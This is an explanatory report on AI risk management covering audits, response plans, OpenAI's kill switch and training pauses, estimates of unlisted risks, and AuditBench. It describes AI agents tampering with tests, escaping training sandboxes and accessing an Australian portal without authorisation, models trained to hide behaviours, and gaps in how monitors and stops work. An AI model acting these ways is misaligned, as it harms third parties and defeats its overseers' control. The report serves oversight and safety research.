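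### Which audits, and how often

Internal auditors, who check whether the developer's own reviews and safeguards work, face the same choice of timing. Gomez and colleagues compare kinds of audit by how much they cost, how long their results last and how much they interfere with a release. They rate this friction high for audits of the model, medium for audits of the systems around it and low for audits of governance.

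Auditors may have to repeat evaluations of a model before it can be released. Many developers already make room for outside evaluations before launch, so adding an audit then may be less of a burden than it first appears. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing a model earlier in development may be infeasible because new versions appear too quickly. An auditor could easily finish a report on a version that the team has already replaced.

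Audits of systems are therefore better suited to training and internal deployment. Auditors can check the logging, access controls and protection of model weights while researchers continue to change the model, so this work usually doesn't delay the release. It also covers risks that a model audit would miss, since a model's ability to refuse harmful requests offers no protection if someone steals the weights. Governance audits should come before the gates, because the other evidence is far less useful if the committee reviewing it cannot stop a launch.

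Gomez and colleagues list four options for audit frequency (annual, half-yearly or quarterly, ad hoc, and continuous) and recommend different frequencies for different subjects. They cite a 2024 estimate that put major model releases about 110 days apart, or more than three a year. An annual model audit would miss at least two of those releases, while a quarterly one would roughly keep pace. A sensible division would be to audit governance once a year and after any major reorganisation, systems quarterly with continuous checks on the logs, and models at gates and trigger points.

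Auditing all three levels costs the most in total, but Gomez and colleagues expect only medium friction, because auditors can schedule the work to avoid critical moments. The plan also needs updating during the year. If researchers adopt a training method in March and auditors don't add it to the plan until January, the method goes unexamined for most of its useful life.

### What early gates cost research

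Many experiments fail or lead nowhere, so requiring approval before each one makes reviewers spend time on work that would have been dropped anyway. If each of forty small experiments waits one day for approval, a team that runs them one after another loses forty working days. A five-day review of the large run that follows would cause much less delay and cover the model the company intends to use. Waiting for approval may also discourage researchers from trying unusual ideas, including ideas about safety.

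OpenAI's own account supports part of this objection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that stricter security for research environments required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. In August 2026, some Astra training and evaluations met the new standards, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into secure environments first because the restrictions had delayed that work too.

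In November OpenAI also acknowledged that safety cases would slow its releases, but argued that they would let it proceed with more confidence. Later that month it cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep a cautious developer from falling behind its rivals. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because common standards would restrain its rivals too. The reports also don't quantify how much the pause set the company back.

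OpenAI's best-documented delays, however, came at least partly from finding weaknesses late, so they do not show that early gates cause long delays. Both followed failures of containment. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. After the September breach, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A thorough review of the environments beforehand might have missed the weaknesses, but it would have let the company choose when to do the work.

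The objection is much stronger against requiring review before every experiment than before each large or unusually dangerous run. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It also applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work. A developer can do the same from the start by using automated checks for small experiments in closed environments and requiring human approval when an experiment grows or gains access to outside systems.

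## Response plans and what they add to a ranking

A review averts harm only if somebody acts on what it finds. A response plan settles in advance who will act, how and by when, before a launch date puts those people under pressure. Take again the training environment in which a model repairs programs and may tamper with their tests. The engineer read the log on Mondays, so a run that lasted from Tuesday to Friday finished before anyone saw the warnings. A plan for that entry could be as short as this:

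| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The log shows ten attempts to change a test file within an hour |
| Owner | The engineer on call, who may stop the run without asking permission |
| Deadline | Thirty minutes after the alert |
| Action | Stop the run, keep the logs, and go back to a copy of the model saved before the attempts began |
| Evidence needed to resume | Corrected scoring software, and no tampering in 200 new repair jobs |

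The trigger should be something people can observe without much argument, such as "ten attempts within an hour". If the trigger is "serious misbehaviour", people may debate whether it has occurred while the run continues. The owner needs the authority to act without approval, because an engineer who must first ask the manager responsible for the launch may not get an answer in time.

The condition for resuming should be just as precise. If the model tampers with none of the 200 jobs, the team can be about 95% confident that it would tamper with fewer than 1.5% of similar ones. That bound may be too weak for a model that will do 100,000 jobs, since 1.5% of them is 1,500. The bound also depends on the model not recognising the test.

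### Which responses reduce harm

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, gives four options for responding to a high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. If the risk is theft of a model's weights, a developer could mitigate it by letting fewer people copy the weights, transfer it by buying insurance, avoid it by not training the model, or accept it by recording it and carrying on.

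Only mitigation and avoidance directly reduce the harm. Insurance compensates the developer if its model is stolen but does nothing for the victims if the thief uses the model in an attack, although an insurer may demand better security before agreeing to cover the loss. Acceptance leaves the risk unchanged but records who made the decision. A register that marks every entry as "treated" can therefore hide how few risks the developer has reduced.

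### What a review is worth

The size of a risk and the chance of detecting it are not enough to tell a team what a review will achieve. It also needs to know what would happen next:

value of review = chance of failure × harm × chance of detection × share of harm the response removes × chance that the response comes in time

Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.1 and would cause 100 units of harm. A reviewer would detect it half the time, and a prompt response would remove 80% of the harm. On average, the review prevents 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 units of harm. If the response comes too late half the time, the review prevents 2 units. If nobody would act on the finding, the review prevents none, however good the reviewer is.

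The team must subtract the value of the reviewer's time and the losses from false alarms from this figure. If the reviewer wrongly reports a failure in 10% of sound cases, and each false report causes a delay that loses 5 units, the average loss from false alarms is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45 units. That is about a ninth of the value of a prompt response, but nearly a quarter of the value of one that is late half the time.

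A review that finds no problem can also be valuable if it lets the team drop an expensive precaution. A finding that comes too late for one model may still change how the team trains the next. But if no possible result would change this project or later ones, the team should spend the hours elsewhere or fix the response plan first.

Improving the response is often easier than improving detection. In the example with late responses, the team could double the value of the review either by detecting every failure or by responding on time to every finding. No reviewer detects every failure, but an on-call rota and a clear rule about who may stop a run might be enough for the team to respond on time to most findings.

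These differences can reorder the ranking. In the earlier example, which divided 100 hours among four risks, risk B received 31 hours on the assumption that someone would fully fix whatever the reviewer found. If the available response would remove only a fifth of B's harm, the best plan gives B about three hours and moves the rest to the other risks. B still has the second-highest expected harm, so the team should also look for a better response to it.

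### OpenAI's rules for alerts and stopping

OpenAI published one of the more specific response plans in August 2026. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

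The important choice is what staff should do when they are unsure whether an attack is real. If letting a real attack continue does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1%. Staff who had to prove an attack before stopping it would wait far too long, so OpenAI's rule rightly requires them to justify continuing instead. Even so, the two periods allow up to an hour between the first sign of an attack and the pause, which is a long time for an agent that works quickly.

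A real incident tested the plan a month later, in the breach of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitor and the first human reviewer reacted quickly, as described earlier. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to the company, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

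The accounts of the incident do not give the alert's priority, so it is unclear whether the 30-minute rule applied. If it did, the confusion was a reason to pause, because nobody had shown that the alert was false. Either way, detection took minutes and the response took hours, so a better monitor would hardly have shortened the delay.

Nine days after the incident, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists this among the company's guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. The rule would help when an engineer sleeps through an alert, but it would not have ended the September run, because someone acknowledged that alert almost at once. The pause should depend on whether someone has resolved the alert.

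In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research workloads. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its code obtains an identification number from Control Room. Any research job that uses AI agents also needs an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job asks a model for output, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
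3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI says output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the order. The delay occurs because the engines briefly store permissions instead of checking them each time. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject every request, so an outage halts research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

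OpenAI put the switch in the inference engines because researchers write and change the code for their own experiments, and a mistake in that code could disable a safeguard. Almost all research passes through a few shared inference programs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A mistake in an experiment's code therefore cannot block the order to stop.

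The 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes this point and adds that the research process around the model may keep running without new output. A program that an agent had already started could presumably keep running too. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or said how often the system has halted jobs and how many of those halts were false alarms. Control Room fixes one of September's two problems, the missing automatic stop, but staff still need to know when to use it.

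### Who decides, and what allows work to resume

OpenAI's arrangements for decisions bigger than a single alert differ in who can say no. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leadership can therefore overrule a worried expert. The September guidelines for training runs instead give several senior managers a veto each, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, so any one of them can block a run.

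The guidelines also make a training run's managers accountable for its safety case and for any incident response, and both count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to prepare, but it could also tempt them to play down an incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a partial remedy, which is to keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

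OpenAI's conditions for resuming work are less precise than its conditions for stopping it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI examined each paused workload separately and let some resume under new controls while others waited for further changes. This was sensible, because a single company-wide decision would have either delayed harmless work or let dangerous work resume too early.

After the September breach, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment work and testing. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI also blocked the route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough. OpenAI then set AI agents to attack the research environment, fixed what they found, and restarted training on 1 October.

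The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI cited one result as reassurance about its existing protections, which was that the agents had not found a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This result does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The standard may be reasonable, since no test can prove that no route exists, but OpenAI described the evidence publicly about three weeks after training had restarted.

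OpenAI has not published a standard for when it will next relax its restrictions. It will train its most advanced models without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not described those safeguards. OpenAI could at least publish the kind of result it wants, such as how long a team of its strongest models must try and fail to escape before it reopens a connection.

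### Grades with consequences attached

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which a team's grade determines what the laboratory may do next. Auditors grade the team's understanding of its own work as a pass, conditional pass or failure. A gap in a noncritical area can lead to a conditional pass. One critical gap is enough to fail the team, even if it answered everything else well.

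| Status of the audit | Who must act | Restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Nobody, though auditors may suggest improvements | None | Not needed |
| Conditional pass | The manager responsible for the work | Remedy the gap by a deadline | Auditors check the remedy in a follow-up |
| Failure | An executive of the organisation responsible | No release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use | Auditors verify the remedy |
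| Unable to assess | The team, which must attend a meeting | Same as for a failure | The audit meeting takes place |
| Appeal pending | A review board | The existing restriction stays | The board revises the finding, or auditors verify the remedy |

The last two rows prevent a team from avoiding a failure by never scheduling the meeting, or from releasing its model while an appeal is pending. The audit also considers what people understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit should not help much.

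Repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, lead to stronger measures. The unit loses its authority to release systems, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards until it has corrected the pattern. If the failures extend across the laboratory, the company must also change its safety framework and research processes.

Individuals, by contrast, should not face discipline or a bad performance review for a failed audit, because Bodkin and colleagues want people to admit gaps so that the team can fix them. OpenAI's plan to count safety in performance reviews differs from this but is compatible with it, because the plan concerns the senior managers who approve training runs.

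No frontier laboratory has tested these rules, and the proposed pilot would not require the company to restrict anything. The grading criteria need trials because auditors may disagree about which gaps are critical. Enforcement is also weak, since research and engineering leaders would impose the restrictions on their own releases and auditors would only monitor compliance. That monitoring could be more effective if the auditor reported to a regulator.

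### Promising to pause

Halting an experiment delays a developer by hours or days, but a developer that stops development altogether could lose its place among the leading companies. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

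Anthropic's reason was that one company stopping on its own could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the arithmetic above, the response would remove some harm at one company but add harm elsewhere, so its overall value might be negative.

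Critics reply that a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and that the new condition removes the promise in that situation. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause and each could cite the others as its reason to continue. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The disagreement depends on what rivals would do during a pause and how much more harm their models would cause. Anthropic's argument is strong when applied to a year-long pause in which careless competitors catch up, but much weaker when applied to a two-week pause to repair a known fault. OpenAI stopped some or all of its most advanced training twice in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But both training pauses were short and followed incidents, so they are poor evidence that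 a company would stop for months because of a warning alone.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so outsiders can at least see when it uses the exception.

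Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to weaken their audits too, and think the strongest remedy is rules that bind every laboratory. Until such rules exist, a developer can still make narrow promises that it is likely to keep. For example, it could promise to halt a particular run when a monitor detects an escape, and to publish its evidence for resuming by a set date. Competition would be a weak excuse for breaking such a narrow promise.

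### A plan for failures that nobody listed

Organisations can write a specific plan only for a failure in their inventory, but some first steps are useful in almost any failure: stopping the activity, preserving the records, notifying the people affected and investigating. Under NIST's framework, organisations should have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. A plan for unknown risks needs a broad trigger, such as any unauthorised access or any behaviour that staff cannot explain.

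OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows the approach working. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had no plan for those particular failures, but it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

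The general plan begins only when someone notices a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. A notification deadline could have shortened the 30-day delay, but not the 54 days before discovery. By late October the company had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

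An alert also helps only if its reader interprets it correctly. Mediafax reports that when OpenAI looked back after the September breach, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Some alerts had been read as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it wanted, even though its requests had left the closed environment. A trigger based on requests leaving that environment would have avoided this mistake, because it does not depend on whether the agent succeeded.

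Stopping also works only on what the developer controls. It cannot recover stolen weights, withdraw a message that an agent has sent, or undo the work a misaligned model has already done on other models. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore call for records that make it easy to find every later use of such a model's output. With slow harms, such as manipulation spread over millions of conversations, there may be no obvious moment to stop.

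A general plan is therefore usually worth less per failure than a specific one. Suppose an unlisted failure has the same probability and harm as the one in the earlier arithmetic, but the chance of noticing it is 10% and the general response removes 40% of the harm. The plan is worth 0.4 units for that failure, a tenth of the value of the specific review and response. But the plan also applies to every other unlisted failure, and across ten such failures it would be worth as much as the specific one. Each failure it catches should then be added to the inventory, with its own trigger and owner.

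## What an incomplete inventory does to ranked review

Ranked review sends people to look at risks that are already on the list, so how much harm it can prevent depends partly on what the list leaves out. Recall is the share of all expected harm that review catches, counting the harm from risks that nobody wrote down:

recall = share of harm listed × share of that reviewed in time × chance of detection × chance of action

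Suppose the inventory covers 70% of the expected harm, reviewers examine 80% of that while a finding would still be useful, they detect 60% of what they examine, and somebody acts on 90% of what they detect. Recall is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.30. About 70% of the expected harm therefore goes unaddressed, even though a manager might be satisfied with any one of the four figures.

The product implies five ways to fail, because a listed risk can miss a timely review by ranking too low or by coming up at the wrong stage. The table follows 100 units of expected harm and assumes that eight are lost because risks rank too low and six because they come up at the wrong stage.

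| What happens | Units of harm | Example from the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lists the risk | 30.0 | The inventory covers changes to the test files but not to the program that runs them |
| The risk ranks too low | 8.0 | The team lists it, thinks it very unlikely and never reaches it |
| The review comes at the wrong stage | 6.0 | A reviewer reads the scoring code after the training run |
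| The reviewer misses the failure | 22.4 | A reviewer reads the code in time but overlooks the flaw |
| Nobody acts on the finding | 3.4 | The reviewer reports the flaw and the run goes ahead anyway |
| Review prevents the harm | 30.2 | An engineer corrects the code before the run |

In this example, perfect detection would raise recall to 0.50, while a complete inventory would raise it only to 0.43. But recall could never exceed 0.70 with this inventory, because improvements elsewhere can't catch harm from risks it doesn't list. The share of harm listed is also the hardest factor to measure. A team that tested its reviewers with planted faults and followed up every finding could calculate that it catches 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43%, of the harm, without realising that this figure covers only the risks it had listed.

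### Why the missing risks are not a random sample

If a developer has listed 90 out of 100 risks and the other ten are typical, the list covers 90% of the harm. But the missing ten are probably worse than typical, because nobody has built a safeguard against them. In the training environment, the blocking program cut the expected loss from eight working days to two, but an unlisted risk that started out just as large would still have an expected loss of eight. If each missing risk is four times as harmful as each listed one, the list covers only 69% of the harm.

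A list of risks that was complete when written can become incomplete when a model gains a new capability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long context, a model's ability to take in very long documents along with a request. Analysts who expected a model to help with biological weapons only through what it had learned in training would have missed that a user could now supply the missing knowledge in those documents.

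Interactions are easy to miss because there are so many. An inventory with 40 components has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, far too many for a workshop to discuss. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a failure may come from how subsystems fit together, so testing a model alone gives a limited view of the system. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. Their analysis may cover earthquakes and fires but leave out fires started by earthquakes, because they lack the resources for a complete model.

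Other risks have no owner. A training team is responsible for its environment and a security team for its network, but perhaps nobody is responsible for the connection between them. This also happens between companies. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many developers judge a new model by the risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. Each increase may look small while the total risk keeps rising, and no company has a reason to put the total in its register.

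### How a ranking confirms itself

Reviewers find failures only in the units they review, which limits how far review can correct a bad ranking. If the team then ranks units by past findings, the units it has reviewed most will tend to rank highest again.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same loop in software that sends police to districts with many recorded crimes. Its model is an urn of coloured balls. Applied to review, the urn has one colour for each of two units, and each ball stands for a recorded finding. The team draws a ball at random, puts it back and reviews the unit of that colour. If the team finds a failure, it adds another ball of the same colour, so that unit becomes more likely to be reviewed again.

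Suppose the two units fail equally often and each starts with one ball. In the long run, every split of reviews between them is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of them will receive at least 80% of the reviews. If a mistaken first ranking leads a team to start with 18 balls for one unit and two for the other, the favoured unit will receive 90% of the reviews on average, however long the process continues.

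If the units fail at different rates, the riskier one eventually takes all the attention, even when the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. This result sounds more alarming than it is, because "eventually" can be a very long time. Ignoring chance, and with one ball each at the start,

balls for the riskier unit = (balls for the safer unit)^(ratio of the failure rates)

If the two units have failure rates of 10% and 11%, the safer unit will have about 1,000 balls by the time the riskier one has twice as many, which no safety team will see happen. At 5% and 15%, the safer unit falls to 6% of the reviews after only 66 findings, although it has a quarter of the failures.

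Reports from people other than the reviewers weaken the loop, because they can come from a unit that nobody is reviewing. Ensign and colleagues derive how much this helps if reports reflect the true failure rates. If two units have failure rates of 10% and 11%, the safer one should receive about 48% of the reviews. It ends up with 46% if reports carry half the weight in the record, 38% if they carry a tenth and 9% if they carry a hundredth. So a few complaints a year will not correct a ranking based mainly on the reviewers' own findings.

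The urn model is pessimistic because safety teams also use judgement and fix what they find. Under the earlier rule for dividing hours, a review that finds nothing lowers a risk's expected harm, so the team shifts hours to other risks. Whether a ranking becomes self-confirming depends on how the team interprets a finding. A team that treats each finding as proof that the unit is dangerous will keep returning to it. Counting findings per hour of review instead of total findings removes much of the bias, as long as every unit still gets some hours.

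### Learning only from what was reviewed

A strict cutoff is worse than the urn, because a unit below it receives no reviews and its record cannot change. Statisticians call this a problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court if released, yet courts use such outcomes to build tools that predict who will appear. Tax authorities have a similar problem when they use past audits to help choose the next ones.

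This problem is known in medicine as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. A diagnostic test can seem more accurate than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. A risk score has the same weakness. Suppose a team gives a high score to 100 of its 1,000 units. It reviews all 100 and a random 50 of the other 900, and its reviewers recognise every failure they examine.

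| Score | Units | Real failures | Units reviewed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Low | 900 | 18 | 50 | 1 |

The score picks out 20 of the 38 failures, or 53%, but it appears to pick out 95% because the team knows of only 21 failures, including those 20. The team can correct the estimate because it chose the 50 low-scoring units it reviewed at random, and one failure among 50 suggests about 18 among 900. This correction is rough, since more than a third of such samples would contain no failures, but without any random reviews the score would have appeared to pick out every failure.

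The correction no longer works if a reviewer chose the 50 units on a hunch. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts can adjust for the factors behind a past decision only if those factors were recorded. A reviewer who avoids a unit because its manager is difficult will rarely record the reason. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard adjustments often fail even when there are no hidden factors. One reason is that if a rule has always excluded a certain kind of case, no reviewed cases can represent it.

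Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly this can go when a model learns repeatedly from only the cases above a cutoff. Put in terms of loans, their example has two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The best available model treats both groups alike. But if a lender has accepted only the smaller group, a tenth of all applicants, it sees repayments from that group alone, and one round of retraining moves the model as far as it can go towards favouring that group.

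Their remedy is to assume a range of possible outcomes for each unobserved case and plan for the worst. The possible error shrinks as the lender observes more cases or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending task, the method did nearly as well as a lender that could see every outcome. A safety team can apply the same idea with simple arithmetic. If it reviews 20% of its units and finds failures in 5% of those, the overall failure rate could be anything from 1% to 81%. If evidence from random reviews shows that no more than 10% of the other units fail, the range narrows to between 1% and 9%.

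### Known gaps and unknown ones

All these corrections apply to units on the list. For risks that are not on it, the best-developed guidance comes from nuclear power, where operators calculate the chance of a serious accident by combining the probabilities of many smaller events. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles uncertainty in these calculations. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns numbers such as how often a pump fails. *Model uncertainty* arises where experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a seal behaves without cooling. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from whatever the calculation leaves out.

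A reactor operator may knowingly leave some risks out of its assessment, such as earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. It can then estimate the worst credible outcome of those risks and how often it might occur, and show that including it would hardly change the result. If the operator cannot justify omitting something the decision requires, the commission's staff will probably reject the application. An AI developer could apply the same test to the risks it has set aside, instead of leaving outsiders to prove that they matter.

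This kind of analysis cannot cover unknown gaps, because nobody knows which outcomes to estimate. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, including safety margins and a programme of monitoring and correction. If the calculated risk is a tenth of the acceptable level, for instance, the missing risks would have to total more than nine times the listed ones to push the overall risk above that level. As of 2025, according to Campos and colleagues, no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate, so developers had no such level to compare their results with.

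### Estimating how many risks are missing

Unknown risks still leave traces that a team can count. Suppose two reviewers search the same training environment separately. The first finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems. If that reviewer finds half of all problems, the 15 must be half of a total of 30:

estimated total = first reviewer's problems × second reviewer's problems ÷ problems in common

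Together the reviewers found 25 different problems, so about five remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, and use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small, the estimate is approximate, and the number of unseen problems could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11.

The method assumes that the set of problems does not change between searches, that the team can tell when two descriptions refer to the same problem, and that a problem found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. The last assumption usually fails in safety review. Obvious problems are easy for everyone to find, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. If the environment also contained 30 subtle problems that neither reviewer had the training to recognise, both lists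 would stay the same, and the formula would still give 30 when the true total was 60.

The danger is greater with AI reviewers, which may share blind spots. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had several models look for faults in a set of tests for AI agents working in biology. One question used an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", and every model missed it, with or without summaries of how agents had answered. Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one reads only code and finds 20 problems, and the other reads mainly data and finds 15, they may have just three in common, which raises the estimated total to 100. It is therefore better to pair people with different training who examine the same material, and to treat a low estimate of missing problems with suspicion.

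A developer with a good incident log can use Good-Turing estimation instead. Suppose it has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them into types, 14 of which have occurred only once:

chance that the next incident is of a new type = types seen once ÷ incidents recorded = 14 ÷ 200 = 7%

The calculation works by removing one incident at a time and checking whether its type still appears in the log. For 14 of the 200 it does not, so each of those would look new if it came next. This assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, which may not be true once a new model arrives. The result also depends on how finely the team divides its types, because splitting "data leak" into six varieties creates more types seen only once.

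Both methods count problems or incidents without measuring their severity. The five unseen problems might all be misleading error messages, or one of them might let a model copy its own weights. If new types make up 7% of future incidents but are 20 times as harmful as the rest, they account for 60% of the harm. A team could roughly estimate this harm by adding up the recorded harm of the 14 one-off incidents, but one very serious incident would dominate the result. The estimates are useful mainly as warnings to keep looking when they are high. A low estimate is a poor reason to stop, because even a single unseen problem could be severe.

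### Forecasting a listed failure that has not yet appeared

A risk can be on the list and still rank too low because no test has ever produced it. If a model misbehaves once in a million requests, a test with a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this danger from small tests. The method measures the probability that a model would comply with each dangerous request, rather than recording only whether it refuses. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones rise predictably as the number of requests grows.

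In their method, −ln(−ln *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, where *p* is the model's chance of complying with the riskiest one. This means that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks ln(1/*p*) by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. That step shrinks ln(1/*p*) by a quarter, and continuing the line gives the other figures:

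| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one works | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in a test. They tried the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

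Estimates that are off by a factor of ten, though imprecise, can still improve a ranking in which risks differ by factors of a thousand. The method doesn't help with unlisted risks, because researchers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability. The researchers also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, whereas real attackers change their methods. Their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, which is far smaller than the increase from a small test to public release.

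### Searching without a list

A risk can be added to the inventory only after somebody finds it. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming by both staff and outsiders, who should have enough expertise, time and access, and whose findings the developer must not suppress. Because this produces many odd results that lead nowhere, they suggest sorting the findings in stages. A quick analysis of possible causes comes first, and only findings that still look serious get a full study of how they could lead to harm. Experts can then spend their time on the few results that might change the inventory.

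AI agents can now do some of this searching, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only use ordinary conversation, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many different passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

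The average covers large differences between models. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs against models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it lost most of its advantage against models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A failure that arises by accident in real training might be hard to find for other reasons. Running the agent repeatedly would help only with models it sometimes gets right, so a 58% success rate per run does not mean that two runs would find 82% of the hidden behaviours.

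One of the tools also shows how searching from a list can make some problems harder to find. It ran 106 prepared tests on each model, many of them about sabotage in high-stakes situations, and gave the agent the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the tool. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. The prepared tests seem to have helped the agent find the problems they exposed but drawn its attention away from some others.

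False alarms are a bigger problem than these success rates suggest. A run counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. If each successful run with the best tool contained one correct guess, 94% of all guesses would be wrong. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would flag a sound model. A developer that used such agents widely would need people or further tests to check what they flagged, and the time for this has to come from the same budget.

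The agents may have missed some planted behaviours because the models did not reliably show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its intended behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B model. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results concern models built on a larger base model, so the check does not apply to them directly, but anyone testing auditors with planted faults should first confirm that the models show those faults.

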